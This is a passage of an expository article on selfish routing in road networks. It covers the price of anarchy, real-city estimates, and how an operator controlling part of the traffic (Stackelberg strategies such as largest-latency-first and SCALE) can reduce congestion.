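Pigou's pair of roads reaches each of these limits if the travel time on the narrow road is x^d instead of x. At equilibrium everyone takes the narrow road, and each trip takes 1. With d = 4, the optimum moves 33 per cent of the traffic to the wide road, where a trip also takes 1. Trips for the 67 per cent who stay on the narrow road then take only 0.2, a fifth of the equilibrium time, so the total travel time is 0.465.

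At higher powers, diverting even fewer vehicles has a greater effect. With d = 100, an operator that moved one vehicle in 22 would cut total travel time to about 0.055, which gives a ratio of 18. The ratio grows roughly like d/log d, so no upper limit holds for all polynomials. Boyles and colleagues note that it can also grow without limit for functions such as 1/(u − x), which rise to infinity as the flow approaches the capacity u.

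Roughgarden and Tardos also proved a guarantee that holds however steep the travel-time functions are, provided they are continuous and never fall as traffic grows. Total travel time at equilibrium is at most the total at the optimum for twice as many vehicles on every trip. To see why, let f be the equilibrium, with total travel time C(f), and let x be any pattern that carries the doubled demand. If travel times stayed at their equilibrium values, each vehicle in x would take at least as long as a driver on the same trip at equilibrium, so Σ x · t(f) is at least 2C(f). Replacing t(f) with the real times t(x) lowers this sum by at most C(f), because a road can become faster only if x is smaller than f there, and the reduction is then at most f · t(f). The total travel time of x is therefore at least C(f).

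In other words, the total travel time when drivers choose their own routes is no more than it would be for twice the traffic if an authority directed every vehicle. This is reassuring where engineers can add capacity cheaply, as in a data network, but less so in a city with no room for more roads.

### Light and heavy traffic

These limits describe networks and traffic levels chosen to make selfish routing look as bad as possible. In Pigou's original pair, the ratio depends heavily on how many vehicles there are:

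| Demand | Total time at equilibrium | Total time at optimum | Price of anarchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 1.13 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1.33 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 1.75 | 1.14 |
| 10 | 10.00 | 9.75 | 1.03 |

Up to a demand of 1/2, the optimum puts everyone on the narrow road. Above that, it sends some vehicles onto the wide road, but private drivers all stay on the narrow road until demand reaches 1, where the price of anarchy peaks. Above 1, the operator can save at most 1/4 in total, which becomes a smaller share of the total as demand grows.

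Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues proved that the ratio tends to 1 in both very light and very heavy traffic in every network with polynomial travel-time functions, provided that each trip's share of total demand stays fixed. In light traffic, the ratio is exactly 1 if each trip has a single fastest route on empty roads, because drivers and planner both choose it. In traffic far above capacity, with the Bureau's function for example, the time to cross an empty road is tiny compared with the congestion delay, which grows with the fourth power of the flow. Each road's marginal cost is then nearly five times its travel time, so a traffic pattern that equalises travel times across routes nearly equalises their marginal costs too.

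The result does not cover all smooth, increasing functions. Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues construct three parallel roads for which the ratio stays above 1 at every level of traffic. Two of the travel-time functions include a sine or cosine of the logarithm of the flow, so their growth speeds up and slows down forever. Real roads are unlikely to behave like this. A more practical limitation is that the heavy-traffic result concerns flows far beyond capacity, where the Bureau's function predicts real delays poorly. A price of anarchy near 1 in heavy traffic means that rerouting would help little, even if traffic is moving slowly.

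Between the extremes, the ratio changes direction as routes come into use or drop out. Wang and colleagues proved that, for linear functions, every change in the routes used at equilibrium happens at exactly twice the demand of the matching change at the optimum. In Pigou's pair, the wide road comes into use at a demand of 1/2 in the optimum and 1 in equilibrium. They also studied a version of the Sioux Falls, South Dakota, network with linear functions. This standard test network has 24 junctions, 76 one-way links and 528 origin-destination pairs. They found 247 changes in the routes used as all demand grew in proportion.

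An operator cannot predict these changes by looking only at the trips for which demand is growing. Using the Bureau's function, Wang and colleagues raised the demand for a single trip in Sioux Falls. The drivers making that trip kept to the same direct road throughout, but at one point drivers travelling between a different pair of junctions stopped using one of their routes.

### Estimates for real cities

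Youn, Jeong and Gastner (2007), in *The Price of Anarchy in Transportation Networks*, were among the first to compute the ratio for real street maps. They took the main roads of Boston and Cambridge from Google Maps, which gave them 88 junctions and 246 one-way links, and assumed a capacity of 2,000 vehicles an hour per lane. They computed the equilibrium and the optimum for traffic from Harvard Square to Boston Common. The ratio varied with traffic volume and peaked at about 1.30, at 10,000 vehicles an hour. It reached 1.24 between Borough and Farringdon stations in London, and 1.28 between Washington Market Park and the Queens Midtown Tunnel in New York.

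Popular accounts of selfish routing often rely on these numbers, but they depend on restrictive assumptions. All the vehicles make the same trip, with no other traffic on the road. In a real city, drivers on thousands of different trips compete for the same alternatives, so a detour that looks empty in the model may already be full. Youn and colleagues also gave every street a speed limit of 35 miles an hour, which removes most of the difference between a highway and a side street. Their travel-time function uses a power of 10 instead of the Bureau's 4, and a steeper function allows a higher ratio. The headline figures are also the peaks over all traffic levels. Youn and colleagues report similar results for other start and end points, and say that networks with many trips at once need more work.

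They also tested Braess's paradox by closing one road at a time. In Boston, closing any one of six links, out of 246, made travel at equilibrium faster. London had seven such links and New York had twelve. Earlier evidence was mostly anecdotes, such as the closure of 42nd Street in Manhattan for Earth Day in 1990, when the expected traffic jams did not appear. The computed cases show that real street layouts can produce the paradox, but they are not a good guide to which streets a city should close, because the list of links changes with the start and end points.

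The price of anarchy tends to be smaller in models with many trips. Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues computed it for Sioux Falls with all 528 pairs of origin and destination and the Bureau's type of function. It was exactly 1 up to about 37,000 trips an hour, rose above 1 in the middle range, and fell to about 1.005 at the city's median of 360,000. They allowed each trip only the five routes that are fastest when the roads are empty. This limits the planner as well as the drivers, and may make the ratio look smaller than it is.

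Zhang and colleagues made the most use of observed traffic data. The regional planning organisation in Boston gave them average speeds for every minute of 2012 on more than 13,000 stretches of road in Eastern Massachusetts. They converted the speeds into flows with a standard traffic model, estimated how many vehicles travelled between each pair of places, and searched for the travel-time function that brought the observed flows closest to a Wardrop equilibrium. They then used these estimates to compute the system optimum for each evening peak in April 2012, on highway networks of up to 74 junctions and 258 links. The price of anarchy averaged about 1.5, ranging from close to 1 on some days to above 2.2 on others.

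These values are probably too high. A ratio of 2.2 is more than selfish routing can cause on any network with the Bureau's function. Zhang and colleagues estimated their own function, which may be steeper, but even then a real highway network would have to come close to the theoretical worst case. The monthly average also includes weekends, and the one Sunday they describe in detail had almost no congestion. If the ratio was near 1 on all nine weekend days, the working days must have averaged about 1.7.

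The method is a likely explanation. Zhang and colleagues divide the total travel time of the observed flows by that of a computed optimum. If they underestimate demand, the optimum includes fewer vehicles than were on the real roads, and the ratio rises even without selfish routing. Errors in converting speeds to flows can have the same effect. The daily values for the medium-sized network also bear no obvious relation to those for the large network that contains it, which is another reason for caution. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the additional routes in the large network, but they also stress that all their numbers are only estimates.

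The Singapore students' individual journeys provide a check. Monnot and colleagues used them to calculate a measure of between 1.11 and 1.22, which Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues describe as an upper bound on the price of anarchy. The measure covers only school trips, some of them by train, but it does not depend on a guess about how many vehicles used each road.

Recent work questions whether total travel time at a fixed equilibrium is the right measure. *A microsimulation based analysis of the price of anarchy in traffic routing* simulated individual vehicles on a version of Braess's network. According to *Bridging the user equilibrium and the system optimum in static traffic assignment*, the simulation included reaction times, acceleration and braking, and the price of anarchy could be much higher than in theory. By contrast, *Overcoming the Price of Anarchy by Steering with Recommendations*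 (2025) cites simulations of Braess's network in which self-interested drivers who learned from experience did significantly better than at equilibrium. Results from a small network can therefore be misleading in either direction, depending on how the modeller represents driving and learning.

Planners may also care about measures other than total travel time. *Modeling Network Congestion under Demand Uncertainty Using Wardrop Principles* (2026) compares the worst congestion that can occur when demand is uncertain, and gives an example in which the equilibrium does better than the system optimum. The equilibrium cannot do better on total travel time, so the price of anarchy is never below 1. *Invariant Price of Anarchy* (2025) studies road charges in Zurich, on a network of 188 junctions and 525 links with 14,178 trips. The charge at which the network appeared least efficient depended on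 how the analysis compared costs between groups of travellers, such as whether a lost minute counts the same for everyone.

### The most an operator could gain

A price of anarchy of 1.30 means that total travel time is 30 per cent above the optimum. Optimal routing would therefore save 1 − 1/1.30, or 23 per cent, of current travel time, not 30 per cent as is often assumed. Zhang and colleagues infer a 50 per cent improvement from their average of 1.5, which by the same formula is a saving of one third.

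| Setting | Price of anarchy | Largest saving in total travel time |
|---|---|---|
| Any network, linear functions | up to 1.33 | 25% |
| Any network, Bureau's function | up to 2.15 | 53% |
| Boston, one trip at the worst traffic level | 1.30 | 23% |
| New York, the same | 1.28 | 22% |
| London, the same | 1.24 | 19% |
| Eastern Massachusetts highways, evening peak | about 1.5 | 33% |
| Singapore, students' journeys | at most 1.11 to 1.22 | 10 to 18% |
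| Sioux Falls, median traffic | 1.005 | 0.5% |

The Singapore and Sioux Falls figures seem the most believable for a whole city on an ordinary day, and they suggest a ceiling on the gain of somewhere between almost nothing and 18 per cent. The gain could be larger on a single corridor at a bad hour. Even a few per cent would be valuable in a large city, since it would require no new roads.

The possible saving could be larger than the price of anarchy implies, because that measure assumes a perfect equilibrium and real drivers, like the Singapore students, are not exactly at one. A navigation service could therefore save some time just by telling people about faster routes. The saving could also be smaller, because all these calculations hold demand fixed. If roads become faster, some people who used to take the train or stay at home will drive, and part of the saving will disappear.

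The savings in the table also assume an operator that routes every vehicle. An operator that routes only some vehicles cannot do better than the system optimum, and how close it can get depends on how private drivers respond.

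## The operator as leader: when private drivers cancel the effect and when they cannot

In the example with 7,000 drivers, an operator moved 500 vehicles to the long road, but congestion did not change because 500 private drivers moved the other way. This is called offsetting. Private drivers take the road space that controlled vehicles leave, so total traffic on each road stays the same. Offsetting does not always happen. On some roads, controlling even one vehicle reduces congestion, while on others an operator must control half the traffic to have any effect.

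### The leader's problem

In the standard model, the operator first commits to routes for its share α of the traffic. Private drivers then settle into a Wardrop equilibrium, taking the controlled vehicles' routes as given. Let g be the flow of controlled vehicles on a road and h the flow of private drivers, so that the road takes time t(g + h) to cross. For a given g, private drivers are at an induced equilibrium when every route they use is a fastest route for its trip at these travel times. This condition does not apply to the controlled vehicles, which may be on slower routes.

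The leader's problem is to choose g so that the total travel time of all vehicles,

Σ (g + h) · t(g + h)

is as low as possible, where h is the private drivers' response to g. The best g and the response to it form a Stackelberg equilibrium.

Private drivers' response to any particular g is easy to predict. They face an ordinary network in which g vehicles are permanently on each road, so Beckmann's potential still applies, with t(g + h) in place of t(h). An induced equilibrium therefore exists, and its road flows are unique if travel time on every road strictly increases with traffic.

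Finding the best g is much harder. The private drivers' response changes direction whenever they abandon a road or start to use one, so total travel time, as a function of g, can have several low points. *Stackelberg Routing in Arbitrary Networks* (Bonifaci, Harks and Schäfer, 2010) reports that Roughgarden proved the problem is NP-hard even when all roads run side by side and have linear travel-time functions. This means that nobody knows an efficient method that solves every case.

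A leader can avoid doing harm without solving the problem. If it sends a fraction α of the equilibrium flow on each route, the private drivers' best response is to supply the rest, and traffic stays as it was. The best choice of g does at least as well, so a leader that chooses it and predicts the response correctly never raises total travel time.

### Control that works from the first vehicle

With a wide road that always takes 1 and a narrow one that takes x, Pigou's pair is the most favourable case for the operator. Private drivers all take the narrow road. Suppose the operator sends its share α down the wide road. The narrow road then takes 1 − α, which is still faster than the wide one, so no private driver moves. Total travel time is

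α · 1 + (1 − α)²

| Controlled share | Private drivers' time | Total travel time | Share of the possible saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.91 | 36% |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.84 | 64% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.79 | 84% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 100% |

The operator reaches the system optimum when it controls half the traffic (α = 1/2). If it controls more, it should leave the extra vehicles on the narrow road.

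The first vehicles moved to the wide road reduce total travel time the most. When everyone is on the narrow road, each vehicle delays the others by a total of 1, as much as its own travel time. Moving one vehicle to the wide road removes that delay without lengthening its own trip, since both roads take 1. Once 30 per cent of the traffic has moved, the narrow road takes 0.7, and moving another vehicle saves the others a total of 0.7 but adds 0.3 to its own trip.

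Only the private drivers benefit. Their travel time falls to 1 − α, while the controlled vehicles still take 1.

### Control that private drivers cancel

Travel time is 1/2 + a on road A and 2b on road B, where a and b are the shares of traffic on each road. Private drivers split evenly between the two. At the system optimum, 7/12 of the traffic uses A, so the operator would like to send more vehicles there.

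With α = 0.2, the operator can put all its vehicles on A. If private drivers did not react, some of the traffic that used to be on B would now be on A, and B would be faster. But private drivers are free to leave A, and they do so until the two roads take the same time again. This happens when 0.3 of them are on A and 0.5 are on B. Both roads then carry exactly what they carried before. The same thing happens for every share up to one half:

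| Controlled share, all on A | Private drivers on A | Private drivers on B | Time on A | Time on B | Total travel time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 0.55 | 0 | 0.45 | 1.050 | 0.900 | 0.983 |
| 0.583 | 0 | 0.417 | 1.083 | 0.833 | 0.979 |

At α = 1/2 the last private driver leaves A. Each further controlled vehicle on A then adds to its traffic, because no private driver is left there to make room by switching routes. Total travel time, which had not changed up to this point, starts to fall, and the operator reaches the optimum at α = 7/12.

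In Pigou's pair, control works from the start because private drivers never use the wide road. In both examples, control takes effect once no private drivers are left on the road that the operator is filling.

Suppose the operator puts no more vehicles on any route than some Wardrop equilibrium does. Private drivers can then make up the difference on every route, which restores the equilibrium travel times and leaves none of them with a reason to switch. If every road gets strictly slower as traffic increases, the total flow on each road must end up the same as in that equilibrium. The operator can therefore change congestion only by exceeding the equilibrium flow on at least one route.

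At equilibrium, 3,376 of the 7,000 drivers take the long road. An operator that sends its vehicles there has no effect until it controls about 48 per cent of the traffic. With 3,800 vehicles, or 54 per cent, it lowers total travel time by 7.8 per cent. With 4,130, or 59 per cent, it reaches the optimum, a saving of 9.4 per cent.

These thresholds assume that private drivers react to the smallest difference in travel time. Suppose instead that they ignore differences of less than two minutes, and that traffic starts at the exact equilibrium. An operator could then move 150 vehicles, about 2 per cent of the traffic, from the short road to the long one. The short road would take 19.3 minutes and the long one 21.2, nobody would react, and total travel time would fall by 3.6 per cent. A small operator could therefore gain more from a little inertia among drivers than from controlling many more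 vehicles. But the operator can't count on that inertia, because the students in Bonn kept changing roads long after there was anything to gain on average.

### The smallest share that makes a difference

In *Stackelberg thresholds in network routing games or the value of altruism*, Sharma and Williamson (2009) define the Stackelberg threshold as the amount of traffic an operator must control before it can lower total travel time at all. For parallel roads with linear travel-time functions, the threshold is the lowest equilibrium flow among the roads that carry more traffic at the system optimum than at equilibrium. It is zero for Pigou's wide road and one half for road A.

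A minor road can therefore greatly lower the threshold. Suppose there is a third road, C, alongside A and B, with a travel time of 0.9 + 2c when it carries a flow of c. C is slow even when empty, so few private drivers use it. At the new equilibrium all three roads take 0.975, and C carries 3.75 per cent of the traffic, compared with 14.4 per cent at the optimum. The operator can easily displace the few private drivers on C, so the threshold falls from 50 per cent to 3.75 per cent.

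Once private drivers have left C, those on A and B spread out so that both roads take 1 − 2c/3. Total travel time is then

c(0.9 + 2c) + (1 − c)(1 − 2c/3)

which is lowest at c = 0.144. The best the operator can do is:

| Controlled share | Lowest total travel time | Share of the possible saving |
|---|---|---|
| up to 0.0375 | 0.975 | 0% |
| 0.10 | 0.950 | 49% |
| 0.144 to 0.50 | 0.945 | 59% |
| 0.631 or more | 0.924 | 100% |

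Offsetting also explains the long flat stretch in the third row. Private drivers still use both A and B, so they cancel any attempt to shift traffic between those two roads. The operator has already put as much traffic on C as it should, so an operator with 15 per cent of the traffic does as well as one with 50 per cent.

This seems to describe a city better than either two-road example. Most cities have some slow alternative that few private drivers use, and an operator with a modest share of vehicles can have some effect by routing them onto it. But congestion does not necessarily change smoothly as the operator's share grows. If an operator doubled its share in a trial and saw no further benefit, that would not show that it had reached the optimum.

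### The share needed to reach the optimum

Private drivers use only the fastest routes available. On parallel roads, an operator that wants the exact system optimum must therefore control every vehicle that the optimum puts on a slower road. Those vehicles make up half the traffic in Pigou's example and 7/12 of it with roads A and B. With road C added, A and C are both slower than B and together carry 63 per cent of the traffic.

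In Braess's network, the operator can maintain the optimum only by controlling all the traffic. At the optimum, every trip takes 3/2 and nobody uses the link between the two junctions, but a trip using that link would take only 1. Every private driver would therefore switch to a route that uses the link.

Partial control still reduces total travel time there. If the operator divides its share α of the traffic equally between the old routes and all private drivers take the link, each narrow road carries 1 − α/2 and total travel time is 2 − α + α²/2. At α = 1/2 the total is 1.625, three quarters of the way from the equilibrium total of 2 to the optimum.

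Korilis, Lazar and Orda, working on communication networks, found conditions under which a leader can produce the optimum. Their method works for parallel links and travel-time functions of one specific form. Bonifaci and colleagues credit Kaporis and Spirakis with later work on the smallest amount of traffic a leader must control to enforce the optimum.

Sharon, Albert and colleagues (2017), in *Traffic Optimization For a Mixture of Self-interested and Compliant Agents*, solved this problem for networks of any shape, with any number of origins and destinations. They compute the traffic flows at the system optimum, then find the largest number of private drivers who could be part of that traffic. Each private driver's route must be the fastest for their trip, since they would otherwise leave it. It must also have the lowest marginal cost for the trip, since the optimum uses no other routes.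 In Braess's network, the route over the link is the fastest and ties for the lowest marginal cost, but the optimum puts no traffic on the link, so the largest number of private drivers is zero.

A linear program can find the largest number of private drivers that meets these conditions without exceeding the optimal flow on any road. Computers solve linear programs efficiently, even large ones. The operator must control the remaining vehicles. So although finding the best routes for an arbitrary share is NP-hard, it is fairly easy to find out whether a share is large enough to reach the optimum and, if it is, which routes to assign.

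Sharon and colleagues applied the method to six standard test networks with the Bureau of Public Roads function:

| Network | Nodes | Saving at the optimum | Controlled share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sioux Falls | 24 | 3.8% | 13% |
| Eastern Massachusetts | 74 | 3.0% | 20% |
| Anaheim | 416 | 1.8% | 20% |
| Chicago, simplified | 933 | 2.3% | 27% |
| Philadelphia | 13,389 | 3.4% | 50% |
| Chicago region | 12,982 | 5.1% | 53% |

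The small networks need much less control than the two-road examples suggest. A network has hundreds or thousands of different trips, and for many of them the optimum assigns the route that is already fastest, so the operator doesn't need to control those drivers. Larger networks need more control. Sharon and colleagues suggest that the optimum uses more routes there, while the number of routes that private drivers would accept grows more slowly.

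The 13 per cent figure for Sioux Falls assumes that the operator can choose exactly which drivers to control, perhaps everyone on one trip and nobody on another. A fleet or an app whose users are scattered evenly over the city would need a larger share, possibly a much larger one. Sharon and colleagues have in mind a scheme in which drivers sign up for tolls in return for a payment, and the authority could at least use the method to decide whom to recruit. An operator could also use it to check whether a given group of drivers is enough.

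These figures, however, are for the exact optimum, and the last part of the saving usually requires the most additional control. With road C, controlling 10 per cent of the traffic brings half the saving, but getting all of it takes 63 per cent. Sharon and colleagues do not compute what smaller shares would achieve on the test networks, so an operator with 5 or 10 per cent of the traffic might get much of the benefit in Philadelphia too.

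The savings are modest, between about 2 and 5 per cent. The saving for Eastern Massachusetts corresponds to a price of anarchy of 1.03. The largest network for which Zhang and colleagues estimated an average price of anarchy of about 1.5 has the same numbers of junctions and links, which is one more reason to distrust their estimate. The saving for Sioux Falls is higher than the 0.5 per cent that follows from Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues' calculation, perhaps because they allowed each trip only five routes.

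### Whether an operator can slow private drivers down

So far private drivers have either gained from the operator's choices or noticed no difference. Counting vehicles is enough to prove that on parallel roads the operator can never make them worse off, however it routes its vehicles and whatever its goal.

The operator's routing cannot leave private drivers with a longer travel time than L, the time at the original Wardrop equilibrium. If it did, every road would now take longer than L, because private drivers use the fastest roads. The roads in use at the original equilibrium took exactly L, and a road becomes slower only if it carries more traffic, so each of them would have to carry more vehicles than before. This is impossible, because those roads together already carried all the traffic and the number of vehicles has not changed.

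The same argument applies to a chain of towns with several parallel roads between each town and the next, because it holds separately for each stage. The argument assumes that demand is fixed, that a controlled vehicle takes up as much road space as any other, and that each vehicle uses only one road in any set of parallel roads.

The last assumption fails in a network with a link across the middle. Suppose the link in Braess's network takes 0.6 instead of no time. At equilibrium no one uses it, because the route over it takes 1/2 + 0.6 + 1/2 = 1.6, while the northern and southern routes take 1.5. If an operator sends a share α of the traffic over the link, each of its vehicles uses both narrow roads, where a private driver uses only one. If private drivers divide equally between the old routes, each narrow road carries (1 + α)/2, and their travel time rises to 1.5 + α/2. The route over the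 link would be even slower for them. An operator that cared about total travel time would not do this, but a careless or hostile one could.

When there are several origins and destinations, even an operator that works for the public good can slow some private drivers. Suppose one unit of traffic travels from a suburb to the city centre, either by a narrow road that takes time x when a flow of x uses it, or by a wide road that takes 1 + r/4 when a flow of r uses it. Another unit comes from a village at the start of the wide road and can reach the city only by that road.

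At equilibrium, the suburban drivers all take the narrow road and need 1. The villagers need 1.25, and total travel time is 2.25. An operator that controls a fifth of the suburban traffic, a tenth of all vehicles, now sends them down the wide road:

| Group | Time before | Time after |
|---|---|---|
| Private drivers from the suburb | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Controlled vehicles from the suburb | 1.00 | 1.30 |
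| Villagers | 1.25 | 1.30 |

Total travel time falls to 2.20, the system optimum. The villagers bear part of the added delay, and they cannot offset the operator's move because they have no other road. The suburban drivers could offset it only by leaving the wide road, but none of them were on it.

This simple case is plausible, since residents often complain when through traffic appears on roads that only they used to need. Total travel time can fall while journeys get slower for people who never agreed to take part.

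### Altruistic vehicles that do not lead

A leader foresees how private drivers will respond, so its routing cannot raise total travel time. Vehicles that try to reduce total travel time without that foresight may increase it instead. In Yi and Wei's model, private drivers and altruistic autonomous vehicles choose routes at the same time. Each altruistic vehicle takes the route with the lowest marginal cost, which is the one that would add least to total travel time if nobody else changed routes. But private drivers do change routes in response, and the vehicle's calculation leaves this out.

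In Yi and Wei's example, the omission does harm. Their network has the same shape as Braess's, plus a direct road from the origin to the destination that takes 18.3 when empty. With one unit of private traffic, every trip takes 13.89 and nobody uses the direct road.

For the first altruistic vehicle, the direct road has a marginal cost of 18.30. The lowest marginal cost among the routes in use is 18.78, made up of 13.89 for the vehicle's own trip and 4.89 in delay to others. The vehicle therefore takes the direct road, which would reduce total travel time by 0.48 if private drivers kept their routes. But its departure frees some road space, and private drivers change routes in response. More of them now use the link across the middle, even though there are fewer private drivers, and a trip over that link causes a lot of delay. After they have settled, taking the vehicle off the old routes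 has saved only 18.27, while its trip on the direct road has added 18.30, so total travel time rises by 0.03.

A leader would compare 18.30 with 18.27 and leave the direct road empty. The altruistic vehicles keep choosing it, and total travel time rises as their share of traffic grows to about 5 per cent. In this example the increase is less than a tenth of one per cent of the total. The private drivers' trips become faster, but the altruistic vehicles lose more time than the private drivers gain.

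Yi and Wei generalize this comparison into a condition for harm. It assumes that travel-time functions are linear, that a single unused route has the lowest marginal cost, and that some technical requirements hold. The first altruistic vehicles then raise total travel time if taking that route adds more to their own travel time than it saves everyone else after private drivers have adjusted. In the example, it adds 4.41 and saves 4.38. The condition is easy to check for a given network, but it applies only to small shares of altruistic vehicles.

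Coordinating the altruistic vehicles through a central controller does not solve the problem by itself. Yi and Wei prove that, with convex travel-time functions, a controller that routes all the autonomous vehicles together reaches the same equilibria as vehicles that decide separately, provided it takes the private drivers' current routes as given. A leader's advantage comes from committing first and anticipating how private drivers will respond. A navigation service that directs its users by marginal cost at current travel times, as Zhang and colleagues propose, would be altruistic in this sense without being a leader.

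Even where altruistic vehicles help, they may help less than a leader would. On roads A, B and C, they stop moving to C when it carries 11.3 per cent of the traffic, because C's marginal cost then equals A's. A leader would continue to 14.4 per cent, which lowers total travel time from 0.9475 to 0.945, because it knows that when a vehicle leaves A, some private drivers will switch to A from B, where each vehicle causes more delay.

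Yi and Wei also show that altruistic vehicles cannot raise total travel time if, at equilibrium, no route has more private drivers than it had at the equilibrium with only private drivers. In that case, the altruistic vehicles could have restored the old traffic pattern by filling exactly the gaps that private drivers left. At the new equilibrium's marginal costs, the routes they actually take are at least as good as the ones that would have restored it. Total travel time is convex in the road flows, so the old pattern cannot have had a lower total. The condition fails in the harmful example because private drivers crowd onto the link.

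The condition always holds on parallel roads and on chains of parallel roads. The evidence is harder to interpret for series-parallel networks, which are built by joining smaller networks end to end or side by side. Hill and Brown (2024), in *Altruism Improves Congestion in Series-Parallel Nonatomic Congestion Games*, argue that altruism reduces congestion on these networks. But Yi and Wei cite a 2023 paper by Hill and Brown as showing that on some of them any positive share of altruistic vehicles makes congestion worse. Both results can be right only if the guarantee depends on something besides the network's shape, such as limits on the travel-time functions or on the degree of altruism. Yi and Wei also cite a proof by Brown and Marden that any incentive scheme designed without knowledge of the network must worsen congestion on some networks if it reduces congestion on others.

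Yi and Wei prove that altruistic vehicles make no difference when all routes take the same time on empty roads and every travel-time function has the same power. A route with a longer travel time then also has a higher marginal cost, so altruistic and private drivers rank the routes in the same way. For example, if two roads each take ten minutes when empty and one has twice the capacity of the other, private drivers put two thirds of the traffic on the larger road, and the system optimum has the same split.

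The result holds for every share, including 100 per cent, so the Wardrop equilibrium of such a network is already optimal. An operator acting as leader can improve on the equilibrium only where the routes differ in something besides capacity, for example where drivers choose between a short road through town and a longer one around it.

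## Routing strategies for the public good and what they guarantee

An operator that acts as leader can find its best routing with simple algebra when there are two roads, but the problem is NP-hard in general, even on parallel roads.

Offsetting partly explains why. The operator usually has no effect on a road until it has displaced the private drivers there, so it must choose which roads to take over. Suppose that three minor roads carry 4, 5 and 7 per cent of the traffic at equilibrium, and the operator controls 10 per cent. It can take over any one of these roads, or the 4 and 5 per cent roads together, but no other combination. With three roads it can check all eight combinations, but with thirty there are about a billion. Many problems that involve fitting items of different sizes within a limit are NP-hard.

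For parallel roads, Marathe and Anil Kumar (2002) devised a method that brings total travel time within any chosen margin, such as 1 per cent, of the lowest possible. The computing time grows only moderately as the number of roads increases and the margin shrinks.

### Two simple strategies

Most of the theory concerns two simpler strategies that Roughgarden proposed. Both start from the system optimum, which is much easier to compute than the best routing for a leader. Largest-latency-first works like this:

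1. Compute the system optimum for all the traffic.
2. Rank the routes it uses from slowest to fastest.
3. Send controlled vehicles down the slowest route until it carries its optimal flow, then move to the next slowest, and stop when no controlled vehicles are left.

Private drivers would avoid the slow routes, so the operator fills those and leaves the fast ones to them.

SCALE computes the same optimum and sends α times each route's optimal flow down that route.

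In Pigou's pair, the optimum splits the traffic evenly. An operator with α = 0.5 that uses largest-latency-first sends all its vehicles down the wide road, which brings total travel time to the optimum, 0.75. With SCALE, the operator sends a quarter of all traffic down each road, even though private drivers would have taken the narrow one anyway. The narrow road then carries 0.75 of the traffic, and total travel time is 0.25 + 0.75² = 0.8125.

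The comparison comes out differently on other networks. Roads A, B and C again take 1/2 + a, 2b and 0.9 + 2c, and the operator controls half the traffic:

| Network | No control | Largest-latency-first | SCALE | System optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pigou's pair | 1.000 | 0.750 | 0.813 | 0.750 |
| Roads A and B | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.979 |
| Roads A, B and C | 0.975 | 0.945 | 0.959 | 0.924 |
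| Braess's network | 2.000 | 1.750 | 1.625 | 1.500 |

On roads A and B, private drivers cancel the effect of both strategies. The operator's share of the traffic is just at the threshold above which largest-latency-first would have an effect. For SCALE to have one, the operator would need to control 86 per cent of the traffic, because SCALE sends only 7/12 of the operator's vehicles to A, and those vehicles must outnumber the half of all traffic that A carries at equilibrium.

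SCALE does better than largest-latency-first in Braess's network. The northern and southern routes take the same time at the optimum, so largest-latency-first does not distinguish between them and fills one before using the other. If it fills the northern route, the narrow road there carries all the controlled vehicles and all the private drivers. SCALE splits its vehicles evenly between the two routes, and Bonifaci and colleagues prove that no strategy can do better on this network.

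The strategies also differ in whom the operator must control. Largest-latency-first ranks the routes of all trips in a single list by travel time. An hour-long commute from a distant suburb comes before a 20-minute detour in town, even if the commuter has only one sensible route and would take it without being told. SCALE controls the same share of drivers on every trip, which suits a navigation service whose users are spread evenly over the city. Different route flows can produce the same optimum, and the result of largest-latency-first can depend on which of them the software computes. SCALE gives the same traffic on every road for any of these flows.

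### Guarantees on parallel roads

Researchers judge a strategy by its worst-case ratio of total travel time, after private drivers have responded, to total travel time at the system optimum. When the operator controls no vehicles, this ratio is the price of anarchy.

Neither strategy ever sends more vehicles down a road than the optimum does, and that alone is worth something. Let o be the optimal flow on a road, g the controlled flow, h the private flow and f = g + h the total. Since g is never more than o, private drivers could fill exactly the remaining gaps, o − g. By the variational inequality, they would not save time by doing so at current travel times:

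Σ h · t(f) ≤ Σ (o − g) · t(f)

Adding the controlled vehicles' time, Σ g · t(f), to both sides gives C(f) ≤ Σ o · t(f). The short proof of the 4/3 limit for linear functions started from the same inequality, so that limit still holds, as does the limit of 2.15 for the Bureau of Public Roads function. This does not rule out a rise in total travel time on a particular network, as long as the total stays within the limit.

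For parallel roads, Roughgarden proved that largest-latency-first keeps the ratio to at most 4/(3 + α) with linear latency functions and at most 1/α with any latency functions. Neither limit can be lowered. Without an operator, the ratio has no limit for arbitrary functions, even on two roads, but an operator routing a tenth of the traffic keeps it to at most 10.

Swamy gives a short proof of the 1/α limit in *The Effectiveness of Stackelberg Strategies and Tolls for Network Congestion Games*. Total traffic is set to 1, and L is the travel time, at the optimum, of the fastest road to which the operator sends vehicles. The operator controls a share α of the traffic, and all of these vehicles are on roads that take at least L at the optimum. The optimal total travel time C(o) is therefore at least αL.

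Private drivers never take longer than L. If they did, every road would take longer than L, because private drivers use the fastest roads. Each road that the operator had not completely filled would then carry more than its optimal flow, and each road that it had filled would carry at least its optimal flow. This is impossible because the roads would carry more vehicles in total than there are.

The controlled vehicles take no longer than they would at the optimum. Where they share a road with private drivers, it takes at most L, and where they have a road to themselves, it carries no more than its optimal flow. Their combined time is at most C(o). The private drivers' combined time is at most (1 − α)L, and L is at most C(o)/α, so

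C(f) ≤ C(o) + (1 − α) · C(o)/α = C(o)/α

A limit of 10 is weak for ordinary roads, since the ratio with the Bureau's function never exceeds 2.15 anyway. Swamy also proves a limit of α + (1 − α)ρ, where ρ is the worst price of anarchy for the type of function used. This limit falls by the same amount with each additional per cent of control. With the Bureau's function, it is 2.04 at α = 0.1 and 1.58 at α = 0.5.

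### Guarantees on other networks

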